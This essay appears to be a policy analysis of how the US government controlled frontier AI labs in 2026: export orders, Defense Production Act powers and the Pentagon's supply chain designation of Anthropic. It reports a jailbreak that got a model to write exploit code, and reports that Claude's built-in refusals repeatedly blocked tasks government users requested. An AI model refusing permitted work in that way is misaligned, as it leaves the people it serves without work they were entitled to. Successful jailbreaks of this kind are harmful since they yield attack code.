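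Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 after the State Department told him that he needed an arms export licence to publish an encryption program he had written. A district court held that source code is speech. In 1999 a panel of appeal judges agreed that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a ban imposed before anyone has spoken. But the appeal court withdrew that ruling when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules in January 2000. The case ended in 2003 without a final decision, so it is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests.

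*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) concludes that the controls failed because knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source software while industry pressed for change. The knowledge did spread, but the controls still constrained companies for years. American firms sold foreign customers software with deliberately short keys, one of which a French researcher broke in 1995. Most people abroad used what the big companies sold them, so many had weak encryption even though they could have downloaded PGP.

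### The order against Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable went to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence.

Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way to get past a model's safeguards through prompting. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to the Treasury Secretary.

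On the evening of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Such letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive*, Commerce had often used them to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never with such a broad scope. This letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. It covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees, but not lawful permanent residents.

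Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that authorises interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia.

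The order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans. But the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, compared what it enabled to a cyber weapon and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in an interview with FOX Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It later tested eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, and reported that all of them could produce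 the same exploit demonstration. If that is correct, the order did not keep this capability from anyone, although a better jailbreak might have exposed more of what Mythos could do.

Commerce began to relax the order on 26 June, when it exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the rule on Mythos. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Lutnick set three conditions in his letter, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. He added that Commerce could bring the restrictions back if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

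Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often than before. The company promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help test them and a large amount of computing power for joint research. Some of these commitments extended work already under way, so it is difficult to tell how much Anthropic conceded because of the shutdown.

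### Legal doubts about the order

Lawyers mainly question whether using a model counts as exporting it. Under the export rules, someone who releases controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States has made a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But Fable's users send prompts and receive answers without ever seeing the weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release of the technology. The Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under the rules, which would have been unnecessary if the rules already covered it.

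The government could respond that foreigners can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained about Chinese labs doing this. The Harvard Law Review compares distillation with reverse engineering. A skilled person can sometimes recover a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but the rules on deemed exports still exempt that version.

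Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, thought the order had a plausible legal basis and suggested another argument for it. Export law covers information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some of a model's answers could qualify if they helped someone build a cyber weapon. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and did not name any controlled item that they would help to make. It also applied worldwide, even to programmers in Canada, which is a poor fit for a regulation about military intelligence in a short list of countries such as China.

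One Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers. It relied partly on the major questions doctrine, under which Congress must clearly authorise executive decisions of great economic or political importance. Legion dropped the suit after access returned, according to its law firm's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (Spencer Fane, 2026). The order was in force for 18 days, though relaxed for some users near the end, and no court ruled on whether it was lawful.

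### Similarities to a secrecy order

The June order counts as classification in the broad sense, because Anthropic kept its models but the government restricted who could use them. Like a secrecy order, it took effect on officials' judgement, and the company had to contest it afterwards. It also shut out some of the people who knew the technology best, as the clearance rules had shut out Gould. Rozenshtein points out that a ban on foreign employees could exclude researchers the company needed to fix the problem.

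But the order did not make any information secret. Anthropic could still discuss the models in public, and any American could lawfully have used Fable if the company had been able to tell Americans from foreigners. A secrecy order normally stops an invention before it reaches the market, whereas Fable was already on sale. The conditions for lifting the order were closer to compulsion than to classification, since Anthropic changed its product and accepted continuing duties under the threat of another ban.

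The order also applied to only one company, which led some observers to see it as punishment for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Before the end of the month, according to Sobhan, OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, which weakens this suspicion a little. But OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received an order three days after its own.

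### Publication and reproduction

Secrecy worked best when the government acted before wide publication and when few people could reproduce the result. Both conditions held for most of the wartime patents. The basic ideas behind nuclear weapons leaked, but fissile material remained scarce and states could guard it. Neither condition held for cryptography by the 1990s, when anyone could read the papers and a single programmer could write PGP.

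A frontier model is more like a nuclear weapon than like PGP in one important way, because publishing the idea does not release the trained model. A reader of a detailed paper about Mythos would still need the chips, data and tacit knowledge to train something similar. Selling access did not publish the model either, because the weights stayed on servers that Anthropic controlled. Anthropic could therefore withdraw Fable within hours, even after its general release, whereas Zimmermann could not have recalled PGP.

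This changes if a company puts the weights online, because the trained model is then as easy to copy as PGP. A January 2025 US export rule, which the Trump administration rescinded that May, controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models but treated widely available weights differently, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. A copy would still not be quite enough to run a very large model, which needs far more hardware than an email program.

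Rivals can also remove the advantage by training their own comparable model, much as American researchers independently worked out the mathematics GCHQ had kept secret. In July 2026 British and American government testers assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer was about to release its weights. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it never reached the most serious level of attack in 41 tests, while the best closed models reached it in about 20. But Kimi K3 did break through a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. An order like the one in June could therefore still have kept the most dangerous abilities from foreign users that summer, but it could no longer have denied them every model able to break into a weakly defended network.

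## When governments compel a company to supply or change its product

A secrecy order or an export ban keeps a technology from others, but it does not make the owner work for the government. To do that without taking over the company, a government has to compel it to supply or change its product.

### Four demands under the Defense Production Act

The main American law for compelling companies is Title I of the Defense Production Act. Rozenshtein analysed it in February 2026, while the Pentagon was threatening to use it against Anthropic. The table matches four demands, from mildest to most far-reaching, with the Act's powers.

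| Demand | Example for an AI company | Power in the Act | Legal support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve us first | Answer the army's requests before other customers' | Priority orders | Well established |
| Serve us on our terms | Supply the same model without the usual limits on its use | Compelled contracts and allocation | Disputed |
| Change the product | Retrain the model so that it stops refusing certain tasks | The same powers, read broadly | Doubtful |
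| Build a new one | Train a kind of model the company has never sold | The same powers, read more broadly still | Agencies claim it, but the Act does not clearly grant it |

The government uses priority orders regularly, including for software. The Act also allows the president to make a company accept a contract, and to allocate goods and services on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires. The government used these broader powers to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War, and to redirect vaccines and medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. But presidents have barely used the allocation power since Korea, according to James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, so courts have had little chance to define its limits.

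The government would need these powers if it wanted Claude without the limits in Anthropic's contract. It could argue that the model and its weights stay the same and only the terms of sale change. Anthropic could reply that the limits are part of the service and it does not sell a version without them to anyone. The regulations let a company reject a priority order from a buyer who will not meet its usual terms, but the Commerce Department can override this. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government.

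The government's best argument for an order to retrain the model is that the Act counts developing a critical technology item as a service. But courts are wary of finding such a large power in vague wording. The order might also violate the First Amendment if a company's choices about what its model refuses count as expression, which courts have not settled.

Some agencies, including the Federal Emergency Management Agency, have claimed they can force companies to accept orders for things they do not normally make. Baker argues that Congress would have had to state such a power clearly. The regulations let a company reject an order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed" unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise.

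Refusing an order outright is risky because the Act carries criminal penalties. Rozenshtein expects a company to comply under protest and ask a court to suspend the order, which can take only days. That might be soon enough for the company to cut off access to a model on its own servers, but not to recover weights it has already handed over.

The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a further condition on Title I. The president must find that a material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. If this condition applies to AI models, the government has a stronger case against a lab far ahead of its rivals than against one of several with similar products. But a court might decide that the condition applies to rationing across a whole market, not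 to an order to one software company.

### The Act's expiry date

Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, and the deadline was 30 September 2026. The stopgap spending bill in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved it to 11 December. President Trump signed the bill on 2 September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. These powers were therefore still in force in early December, but would expire within days unless Congress acted again. Congress had passed short extensions in November and December 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) and its 2026 update.

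The government kept using the Act after the original deadline. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes payments in October for a gas pipeline and power lines. These were subsidies under another part of the Act, not orders to companies, but they show how broadly a president can define national defence.

A House bill would extend the Act to 2031 and limit the priority powers to a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A House committee approved it 41–0 in April, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a Senate version. The new limit might not restrain a president much, since presidents declare national emergencies themselves.

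### Products that their makers cannot open

A company can design its product so that the company itself cannot do what a government might ask. In 2014 Apple changed the iPhone's encryption so that it could no longer extract most of the data from a locked phone. The FBI faced this obstacle after a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015, when it had an attacker's iPhone but not the passcode.

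In February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would remove an iPhone's protections against guessing the passcode, such as a setting that could erase its data after ten wrong attempts. The FBI needed Apple because an iPhone accepts only software that Apple has signed. Apple fought the order and told the court that the work would take six to ten people two to four weeks. The FBI withdrew its request in March after someone else helped it open the phone.

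Compliance was still possible under Apple's design, but the design forced the government to demand new software. Previously, the government would have asked Apple to use a tool the company already had.

In a New York drug case, Apple still had such a tool because the phone ran an older operating system. The magistrate judge refused the government's request anyway, finding that it wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer". Since this judge would not order Apple to do a familiar task, while another ordered it to create new software, the legal limit clearly did not depend on technical difficulty alone.

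Neither case reached an appeals court, and both concerned the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders they need to exercise their other powers. Rozenshtein thinks the government would have a stronger position under the Defense Production Act, because Congress meant that law to compel companies. Courts might still hesitate to make a company build something fundamentally at odds with its product.

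Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 is meant for demands like the FBI's. Under the act, a minister can order a company to maintain the ability to give the authorities access to data, after considering whether this is technically feasible. The company is not allowed to reveal the order.

In February 2025 newspapers reported that Britain had given Apple such an order for backups protected by Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting under which only the user holds the keys. The order reportedly covered users worldwide. Apple stopped offering the setting in Britain that month and challenged the order before a tribunal. American officials announced in August that Britain had agreed to drop the demand, but in October the Financial Times reported a new order limited to British users.

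By withdrawing the feature, Apple avoided building a way into everyone's protected backups. But the design protected customers only as long as Apple could offer it. New British users had to use ordinary backups. Apple holds the keys to those backups and can hand over their data when the law requires it.

Lavabit, a small American email company, closed rather than keep operating under surveillance. In 2013 the FBI wanted data about one user, widely understood to be Edward Snowden, who had leaked secret documents about American surveillance. Its owner, Ladar Levison, offered to collect the data himself for a fee. The government instead obtained an order for Lavabit's encryption keys, which could have exposed the traffic of all its roughly 400,000 users. Levison first supplied the keys as a printout in tiny type. After a judge fined him $5,000 a day, he handed over usable keys and shut the service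 down.

Shutting down Lavabit denied the FBI any future messages to read. A shutdown would protect a frontier AI company much less, because the weights and hardware would still exist and the government could take them. Levison also owned his company and could decide alone, whereas a large AI company has investors and customers who would object.

An AI company can't copy Apple's design, because even if it trains a model to refuse certain tasks, it can still retrain the model. The refusals might still help legally, because the government would have to order a change to the product and not just to the contract. But the company could not honestly tell a court that it was unable to comply.

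### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic agreed to a contract with the Pentagon in the summer of 2025. The company had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon accepted both limits. The military came to use Claude widely for intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations, according to *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026).

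In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department 180 days to make all its AI contracts allow "any lawful use". The military would then decide how to use a model, limited only by law. On 24 February he told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to accept these terms by the 27th, and threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act. Anthropic refused on the 26th, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later court opinion.

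On 27 February the government moved to drop Claude instead of carrying out its threat to force Anthropic to supply it. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology immediately. Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, gave the military six months to switch to other products, and announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do business with Anthropic.

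Hegseth made a formal determination on 3 March. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

The determination relied on two laws that let the government keep risky suppliers out of its systems. One, known as section 3252, covers defence contracts. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), can apply across the government. Congress passed both with foreign threats in mind. Endrias and Rozenshtein knew of only one public use of either law before the Anthropic determination: a 2025 order against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties.

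Anthropic had to challenge the decision in two courts. Challenges under FASCSA must go to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, so the company filed its FASCSA challenge there and its section 3252 challenge in a district court in California.

### The California judgment

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on every claim except one, that Trump had exceeded his own authority. According to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article by the technology trade association CCIA, she found that the supply chain risk designation was unconstitutional retaliation based on an "empty invocation of national security". Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reported that she also found Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security. According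 to Huamani, the Pentagon's offence was to punish Anthropic for criticising its views on the use of AI.

Endrias and Rozenshtein had predicted in March that officials' statements would hurt the government's case. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal", and Trump had called it "radical left". These remarks sounded more like punishment than a technical finding about a supplier.

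They also argued that section 3252 did not fit the dispute. The section concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Anthropic had put its limits in a contract that the Pentagon read and signed.

### The D.C. Circuit's decision

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA exclusion by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

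The main dispute was over what counts as a supply chain risk. FASCSA covers the risk that someone will "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use. Anthropic argued that this requires bad intent. The majority disagreed, because "manipulate" can simply mean to control something skilfully, and "deny" can mean to refuse. On this reading, the law applies to what a supplier does, whatever its reasons.

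The majority also found factual support for the Pentagon's worry. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Anthropic and the Pentagon had also disagreed about whether their contract barred Claude's use in a military operation then under way overseas.

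Anthropic had said earlier that its two contractual limits had not affected any government mission. Both accounts could be true, because a model can refuse a task for reasons unrelated to those limits, though a commander whose request fails may not care why.

The majority rejected Anthropic's free speech argument as well. It found that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over the company's support for more AI regulation. It also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision.

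Judge Karen Henderson dissented on the meaning of the law, reading its text and history as covering deliberate subversion by "nefarious actors" through deception. She warned that under the majority's definition, a contractor becomes a security risk if it is willing and able to enforce a limit that the Pentagon finds unreasonable.

Henderson's reading fits the wording better. Sabotage and introducing malicious functions are hostile acts, and "otherwise manipulate" ends the same list, so it likely refers to hostile acts too. The majority's reading better protects the military from a system that stops working in combat, which is dangerous whatever the supplier intended. Congress could have written a law against that danger, but it probably did not do so in 2018.

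### How both rulings can stand

The two courts ruled on different exclusions under different laws. Section 3252 refers to an adversary, while FASCSA refers to a risk from "any person", which gave the D.C. Circuit more room to include an American company in a contract dispute. The California judgment does not bind the D.C. Circuit, and the court owed no deference to Judge Lin's findings.

The rulings are harder to reconcile on the government's motive. Both exclusions came from the same determination by Hegseth, which Judge Lin saw as retaliation and the majority in Washington saw as a disagreement about an important contract term. Part of the difference may come from how much each court trusted the Pentagon. The majority called for more deference on national security.

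Anthropic's win did not get Claude back into the Pentagon. The FASCSA exclusion by itself lets the department remove the models from its systems and bar contractors from using them in defence work.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same panel or the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. Anthropic also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

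The rehearing request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. Morse points to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are weak evidence for a prediction, but the split decision and the disagreement with the California court also make a rehearing more likely.

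### The military's objection and the company's

The military does not want a supplier to decide, during an operation, what the military may do. Endrias and Rozenshtein, who thought the designation unlawful, accepted that a supplier with this power creates a single point of failure. An AI company can update its model, withdraw access or train the model to refuse new kinds of request, whereas a missile manufacturer cannot normally stop a missile it has already delivered. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to block uses that the department considered authorised.

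The FBI sought an order against Apple because Apple could change the iPhone's software, whereas Anthropic became a risk to its own customer because it could change Claude. A military that ran its own copy of a model could control the updates, which is one attraction of models with published weights, but it would still have to deal with the refusals already trained into them.

The military also has a democratic argument on its side. Voters can remove the president but not Amodei, and the majority held that the president and the secretary must balance the competing risks. But this argument supports the government's right to choose its suppliers more than a right to make a particular company supply it. Rozenshtein argues that Congress should set the rules for military AI, in which case neither the Pentagon nor a company would make these decisions.

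Anthropic objects that the government punished it for refusing to change terms that both sides had agreed to. If the Pentagon no longer liked the contract, it could have declined to renew it and bought from someone else. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, fears that the D.C. Circuit's decision will let the government use a security law to extract better terms from other contractors. CCIA wants to protect its members' bargaining power, but Henderson made much the same point.

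Anthropic's supporters also accuse the government of contradicting itself. In the same week, officials treated Claude as so essential that they might force Anthropic to supply it and so dangerous that every agency had to stop using it. According to the Wall Street Journal, American forces used Claude in strikes in Iran within hours of the ban. Endrias and Rozenshtein conclude that the supposed danger cannot have been urgent.

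This is good evidence against the claim of an emergency, but weaker evidence against the underlying worry. A buyer has the most reason to fear an unreliable supplier when it depends on that supplier heavily, and heavy dependence is also why replacing the supplier takes months. That worry calls for a gradual move to other suppliers, but it doesn't explain an attempt to cut the company off from all its business partners.

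### Blacklisting as punishment or as a buyer's choice

The Pentagon's decision to stop buying Claude was a buyer's choice. Buyers also commonly specify what their contractors may use in the work they pay for, so the ban on using Claude for defence work could be an ordinary purchasing rule.

By contrast, Hegseth announced that military suppliers could do no business at all with Anthropic, even in their private dealings. Those suppliers include Amazon and Google, Anthropic's cloud providers, so Anthropic might have lost its computing power. Protecting the Pentagon's own systems did not require this ban, and Endrias and Rozenshtein found no authority for it in section 3252. When Congress wanted similar restrictions on Huawei, it passed a separate law.

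Whether the blacklisting was a punishment or a precaution, the government would have had no reason to keep it if Anthropic had accepted "any lawful use", because the Pentagon considered the contract limits themselves to be the risk. Asking whether the government would have lifted it therefore cannot distinguish the two motives.

The timing and reach of the measures are better evidence. Hegseth set a deadline and threatened compulsion, and when Anthropic refused, he took much broader action than he needed to. Trump also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not cooperate while agencies phased out its products. Together, the February measures punished a refusal, which makes them compulsion. The exclusion that the D.C. Circuit upheld is closer to a buyer's choice, because it covers only the Pentagon's systems and work the Pentagon pays for. It is still unusually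 harsh, because it puts an American company in a category that the government had previously used in public only against a foreign one.

The Pentagon's treatment of OpenAI could help show whether it was really worried about Anthropic's limits. The day after the February designation, OpenAI announced its own classified contract with the Pentagon and published three limits, including bans on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. If these bind the military as tightly as Anthropic's did, the Pentagon punished one company for terms it accepted from another. But Endrias and Rozenshtein note that OpenAI's limits may only refer to existing law and Pentagon policy, which the government can change. In that case, the Pentagon would have had a real reason to prefer OpenAI's contract.

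Endrias and Rozenshtein compared the February measures to the start of a partial nationalization, in which the government destroys a company whose technology it cannot seize. Anthropic survived and did not give up its limits under the pressure. It was releasing frontier models again by June, when the export order interrupted the releases. The Pentagon could manage without Claude partly because other labs were willing to supply it, and some had reportedly accepted its terms before the deadline. A military with several suppliers has less reason to force any one of them to work for it, but it also loses less by punishing one that refuses.

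## What a state would gain by seizing an AI company, and when it would try

The Pentagon could drop Claude because other companies sold similar models. A government without that alternative would have to compare what it could buy from a lab with what it could get by seizing it. Economists developed a theory of this choice in the 1970s and 1980s, after many governments had nationalized foreign-owned mines and oil fields.

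### The obsolescing bargain

The economist Raymond Vernon set out the basic problem in 1971, in a theory now known as the obsolescing bargain. Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004) explain it in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*. Before a foreign company invests, it can choose between countries and has skills that the host country lacks, so the host offers it good terms. Once the company has built a mine, for example, it cannot move it, which gives the government leverage. Meanwhile, local firms learn the business and could eventually replace the company. If the mine also proves much more profitable than expected, the government concludes that it made a poor deal. It then demands more, beginning with higher taxes and sometimes ending with expropriation.

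How much a company loses in a seizure depends partly on its allies. When Chile nationalized its copper mines in 1971, the American company Kennecott had allies in Chile and abroad, and it got nearly full compensation. Anaconda, another American company, had no allies in Chile and got nothing.

Jonathan Eaton and Mark Gersovitz added in the 1980s that a foreign owner often brings skills as well as capital. A government that takes the capital may lose the skills, so it gains less from seizure when production depends on those skills.

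Evidence from manufacturing fits this. *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* (Kobrin, 1987) studied 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries and measured each parent company's bargaining success by the share of the subsidiary it owned. Power could shift to the government where the technology was mature. Where the technology kept changing and factories in several countries depended on each other, the company's position weakened very slowly or even improved. A government that takes such a factory gets the current product but may not get later ones. Even oil companies regained some bargaining power when drilling moved into deep water and became harder.

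### The record in oil

*Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin, 2011) asks why governments nationalize oil fields. If private owners run the fields better, a government should do best by leaving them in private hands and taxing the profits. It could even set a tax that rises with the oil price.

They answer that nobody can hold the government to such a tax deal, because the government is both a party to the deal and its enforcer. The company is safe only while the government values future revenue from a well-run industry more than taking everything now. When oil prices are very high, seizing the industry immediately can be worth more than that revenue, so the government may nationalize even though it knows the industry will produce less.

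The published study covers 1960 to 2006. An earlier version, which the same economists summarised for VoxEU, used 73 nationalizations of foreign-owned oil producers between 1960 and 2002. Most took place in the 1970s, when oil prices were at historic highs. They almost stopped in the 1980s and 1990s and returned when prices rose again in the 2000s. Governments were more likely to nationalize when the price was above its long-term trend, and when their countries were less democratic or had fewer constraints on the executive.

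These results hold within countries as well as between them, so they do not simply reflect permanent differences between countries such as Norway and Venezuela. Events that change several things at once are harder to rule out as an explanation. For example, a revolution can weaken a country's institutions and also bring to power people who believe in state ownership.

Prices do not fully explain the timing either. Andersson observes that practically all countries stopped nationalizing foreign companies within about five years of the mid-1970s, though oil was still expensive for much of that time. This also seems to contradict Vernon, whose argument implies that governments should have kept getting better at running the companies themselves. A simpler explanation, at least for oil, is that there was little left to take. *Productivity, Nationalization, and the Role of “News”* (Çakır Melek,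 2014) reports that more than 35 countries expropriated oil companies between 1970 and 1976, and that these takings covered over 70 percent of the world's 1970 production. Governments may also have encouraged each other. Mahdavi (2014) argues that nationalizing becomes much easier for one country as others do it.

Çakır Melek also measured how much productivity the new owners lost. The table shows barrels produced per worker, relative to the American oil industry, in the five years before and after each seizure, with the year of the seizure set at 100 for each country.

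| Country and year | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algeria, 1967 | 37.8 | 26.6 | 30% |
| Venezuela, 1975 | 130.9 | 86.4 | 34% |
| Peru, 1985 | 158.5 | 74.5 | 53% |
| Colombia, 1974 | 194.4 | 77.5 | 60% |

The loss of skilled foreigners seems to be an important reason. In Algeria, their share of managers' and engineers' jobs fell from 98 percent in 1962, the year of independence, to 28 percent in 1971, though some would have left after independence anyway. Output per worker also makes seizure look somewhat worse than it was, because state oil companies hired many more local workers, which lowers output per worker even if the country pumps just as much oil.

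Venezuela's oil industry began to suffer long before the government seized it. The government stopped granting new concessions in the late 1950s, and the companies, expecting to lose their fields, explored less and pumped more. Using a model of the industry, Çakır Melek estimates that nationalization reduced its profits by 65 percent between 1961 and 1980. A sudden seizure would have caused more disruption at first but smaller losses in the long run. If AI companies react the same way, years of threats could make them cut back on long-term research even if the government never seizes them.

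### Oil fields and AI labs

A frontier lab's data centres are much like an oil field in that they cost billions and the lab cannot easily move them. Vernon's theory therefore predicts that the government will demand more from the labs as they build more of them.

Its research makes the lab more like Kobrin's manufacturers with changing technology. A new model can be out of date within months, so a government that wants to stay at the frontier needs the people and systems that will build the next one. This gives the lab bargaining power that an oil company lacks once its wells are running.

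High oil prices also tempt governments partly because they may not last. AI, by contrast, will probably become more valuable to states. By Guriev and colleagues' reasoning, this is a reason to leave a lab alone, because seizing it now puts its better future models at risk. But that reason disappears if officials come to believe that one model will be decisive, or that the next six months matter more than the following ten years.

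The evidence on institutions is somewhat reassuring for American companies, because American courts and Congress can constrain a president more than their counterparts could in most countries that nationalized oil. But the oil companies in the study were foreign. An American lab has more political influence at home than those companies had in their host countries, though it is less able to take its next investment elsewhere.

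### A worked example

A simple inequality brings these considerations together. A state gains more by seizing a company than by buying access to its technology if

rV − c > bV

Here V is the technology's full value to the state, and r, the retained share, is the fraction of V that survives seizure. The cost of seizing, c, includes compensation, lawsuits and political opposition. Finally, b is the fraction of V that the state could get by buying access, after subtracting what it pays.

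Suppose r is 0.5, c is 10 and b is 0.3. These numbers are invented, although a retained share of 0.5 would not be unusual among the four oil industries.

| | V = 100 | V = 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Seize (rV − c) | 40 | 140 |
| Buy access (bV) | 30 | 90 |
| Advantage of seizing | 10 | 50 |

The state gains by seizing in both cases, but it gains five times as much when the technology is three times as valuable, because the cost of seizing stays the same. This is a simple form of the oil-price effect. Rearranging the inequality shows that the state gains from seizing whenever V is greater than c ÷ (r − b), which is 50 here.

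The result reverses if r is smaller than b. With r at 0.2, the state gets 10 by seizing and 30 by not seizing when V is 100, and 50 and 90 when V is 300. Seizing then always leaves the state worse off, and its loss grows with the technology's value. The result therefore depends heavily on how much of a lab's value would survive seizure. Releasing weights, spreading development and strengthening legal protection would each change some of these terms.

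### The argument that seizure destroys a lab

jhallard argues, in effect, that r is very low. The essay imagines a government that makes three demands of Anthropic. It first wants an existing model without the contractual restrictions, and gets it. Within three months better commercial models are available, and within a year hobbyists may be running something better at home. It then demands the newest model, and when that model refuses some military tasks, the government orders the company to train the refusals out. After a legal fight the company complies.

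The company delivers the retrained model, but takes twice as long as usual. Employees stop working late and spend more time writing memos to protect themselves. Within a month three or four senior people leave. The first to go are probably alignment researchers, who work on making models behave as intended, because the order affects their work most and many of them are rich enough to give up their shares. Other researchers then have to take over systems that only the people who left understood, which slows down the whole company.

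Investors react next. They had valued the lab on the assumption that it would keep improving quickly, and the lab was counting on their continued investment when it promised to buy billions of dollars' worth of computing power. Once investors see that the government can requisition the lab's technology, they lower their valuation, and the lab struggles to pay for the computing power.

The government cannot let the lab go bankrupt, because some of the largest American companies have invested in it or sell it computing power. It guarantees the lab's debts and in return demands board seats, regular reports and more classified work. Security clearances limit which staff may discuss a project. Employees who came for the money leave as their shares lose value. Customers leave for better products, and the lab loses the data they supplied. The government ends up controlling a company that has fallen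 behind, while the best work has moved to domestic competitors, foreign labs or open source. jhallard put the American lead over Chinese labs at about seven months in early 2026, so even a short disruption could erase that lead.

This is a thought experiment, and its later steps depend on the earlier ones. The departures are the most plausible part, since staff eventually left Power Jets and skilled foreigners left the oil industries. The financial collapse is more doubtful. jhallard suggests that the threat of government involvement is enough to start it, before the government has seized anything.

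Anthropic's experience in 2026 is evidence against that. Anthropic had gone public by November despite the blacklisting and the export order. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, calls the share offering a blockbuster. Its research did not visibly slow down either. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before.

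But Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's demand, which may have strengthened its employees' loyalty. In jhallard's scenario, the departures start after the company gives in and retrains its model. The events of 2026 show that a lab can survive heavy pressure, but they are weak evidence of what would happen if a government took one over and started giving its researchers orders.

### How quickly a seized model would age

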